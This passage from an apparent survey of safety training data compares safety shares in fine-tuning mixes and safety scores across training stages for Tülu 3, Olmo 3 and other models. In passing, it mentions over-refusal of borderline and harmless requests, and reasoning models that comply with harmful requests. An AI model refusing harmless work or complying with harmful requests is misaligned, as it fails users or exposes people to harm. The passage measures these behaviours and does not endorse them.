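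Adding safety examples improved the reasoning model on average, with by far the largest gain on AlpacaEval. The model's base mix came entirely from a reasoning dataset, and adding multilingual or ordinary chat data also raised its AlpacaEval score. The safety examples probably helped because they also taught the model to hold an ordinary conversation. Whether safety data reduces general ability therefore depends partly on what the rest of the mix lacks.

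The starting model also matters. Tülu 3 trained base models to follow instructions and to refuse in the same run. The experiments with full-weight safety tuning started from finished chat models, so the tuning could damage abilities the models already had.

None of Tülu 3's eleven general tests is designed to detect over-refusal, so they could miss the kind Llama 2 showed on borderline prompts.

### Safety shares in recent reports

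Only some recent reports give enough detail to calculate a safety share. The table includes preference training (DPO) where the counts are available.

| Model | Stage | Safety examples | All examples | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (2024) | SFT | 110,983 | 939,344 | 11.8% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | SFT | 110,295 | 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | DPO | 26,671 | 259,922 | 10.3% |
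| Olmo 3 Think, 7B (2025) | SFT | 89,642 | 2,268,468 | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | DPO | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% |
| A.X K2 (2026) | Main SFT | not stated | not stated | about 0.9% |
| Manacá (2026) | Separate safety stage | 1,819 | about 3,030 | 60% |

(The row for Manacá is the mix with 40% general data.)

All of these counts include some harmless requests with helpful answers, so refusals make up a smaller share. The counts also measure different things. Manacá's 60% applies only to its short safety stage, and safety data makes up about 0.6% of the total when the general training before that stage is included.

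In the main SFT stage described in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), safety data appears to make up 0.88% of the examples but only 0.14% of the tokens, which would make the average safety example about a sixth as long as the average example overall. When the loss is averaged over tokens, as is usual, the token share is the better guide to the safety data's influence. Even so, 0.14% is about 80 million tokens, several hundred times as many as 2,000 short refusals contain.

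Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 Instruct both draw about 110,000 safety prompts from the same three sources, but Olmo 3 Instruct has more than twice as much data overall, so its safety share is 5.1%, compared with 11.8% for Tülu 3. This is close to a natural experiment in which the share of safety data changes but the number of prompts doesn't. After SFT, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 93.1 on safety and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct scored 89.5, so safety didn't collapse at the smaller share. But the base models and the rest of the data also differ, and Olmo 3 Instruct started from a reasoning model that had already been through SFT on safety data, so the comparison can't show whether the smaller share caused the 3.6-point difference.

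Other developers disclose less. *Motif 3* (2026) lists instruction following, reasoning, coding, knowledge and agentic tasks in its SFT mix, but no safety category. The mix's main sources are existing NVIDIA datasets, which could still include safety examples. *State-of-the-Art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), Infosys's report on its Mify-Coder model, says the team adjusted the proportion of safety data during training to limit refusals of harmless requests. Its account of that process doesn't give the proportion.

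System cards for closed models usually report safety test results in detail but describe the training data only in general terms. Outsiders therefore can't calculate what share of the training data is safety data for most of the widely used models.

### Changes after supervised fine-tuning

Even when the SFT mix is public, later training makes it hard to tell how the mix affected the released model's safety. The table shows average safety scores after each training stage. The two projects may have used different test settings, so comparisons are more reliable within a row than between rows.

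| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Tülu 3, 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct, 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

The two smaller Tülu 3 models lost more than five points in DPO, although about 15% of the prompts collected for that stage were safety prompts. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 7.6 points over DPO and reinforcement learning combined, a large loss compared with the 18.4 points that the safety data had added in SFT. Lambert and colleagues ran their ablation only at the SFT stage, so it doesn't show how much of that gain would remain in a finished model.

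Reinforcement learning can also improve safety without a dedicated safety set. Ettinger and colleagues made Olmo 3.1 Think by continuing to train the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from 750 to 2,300 steps on mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6, nearly as large a gain as Tülu 3's entire safety set produced. The researchers don't explain the rise. The roughly 7,000 chat prompts taken from Tülu 3's SFT data may have included some safety prompts, or the model may have become better at reasoning about requests in general.

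The content of the safety answers may explain another large difference. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct scored 89.5 and the reasoning model of the same size scored 65.8. Their safety prompts came from the same three sources and made up similar shares of the data. But DeepSeek-R1 generated the reasoning model's safety answers, and models trained on its output often comply with harmful requests. Olmo 3 Instruct also had an extra round of SFT and doesn't write out its reasoning, so the answers may explain only part of the gap.
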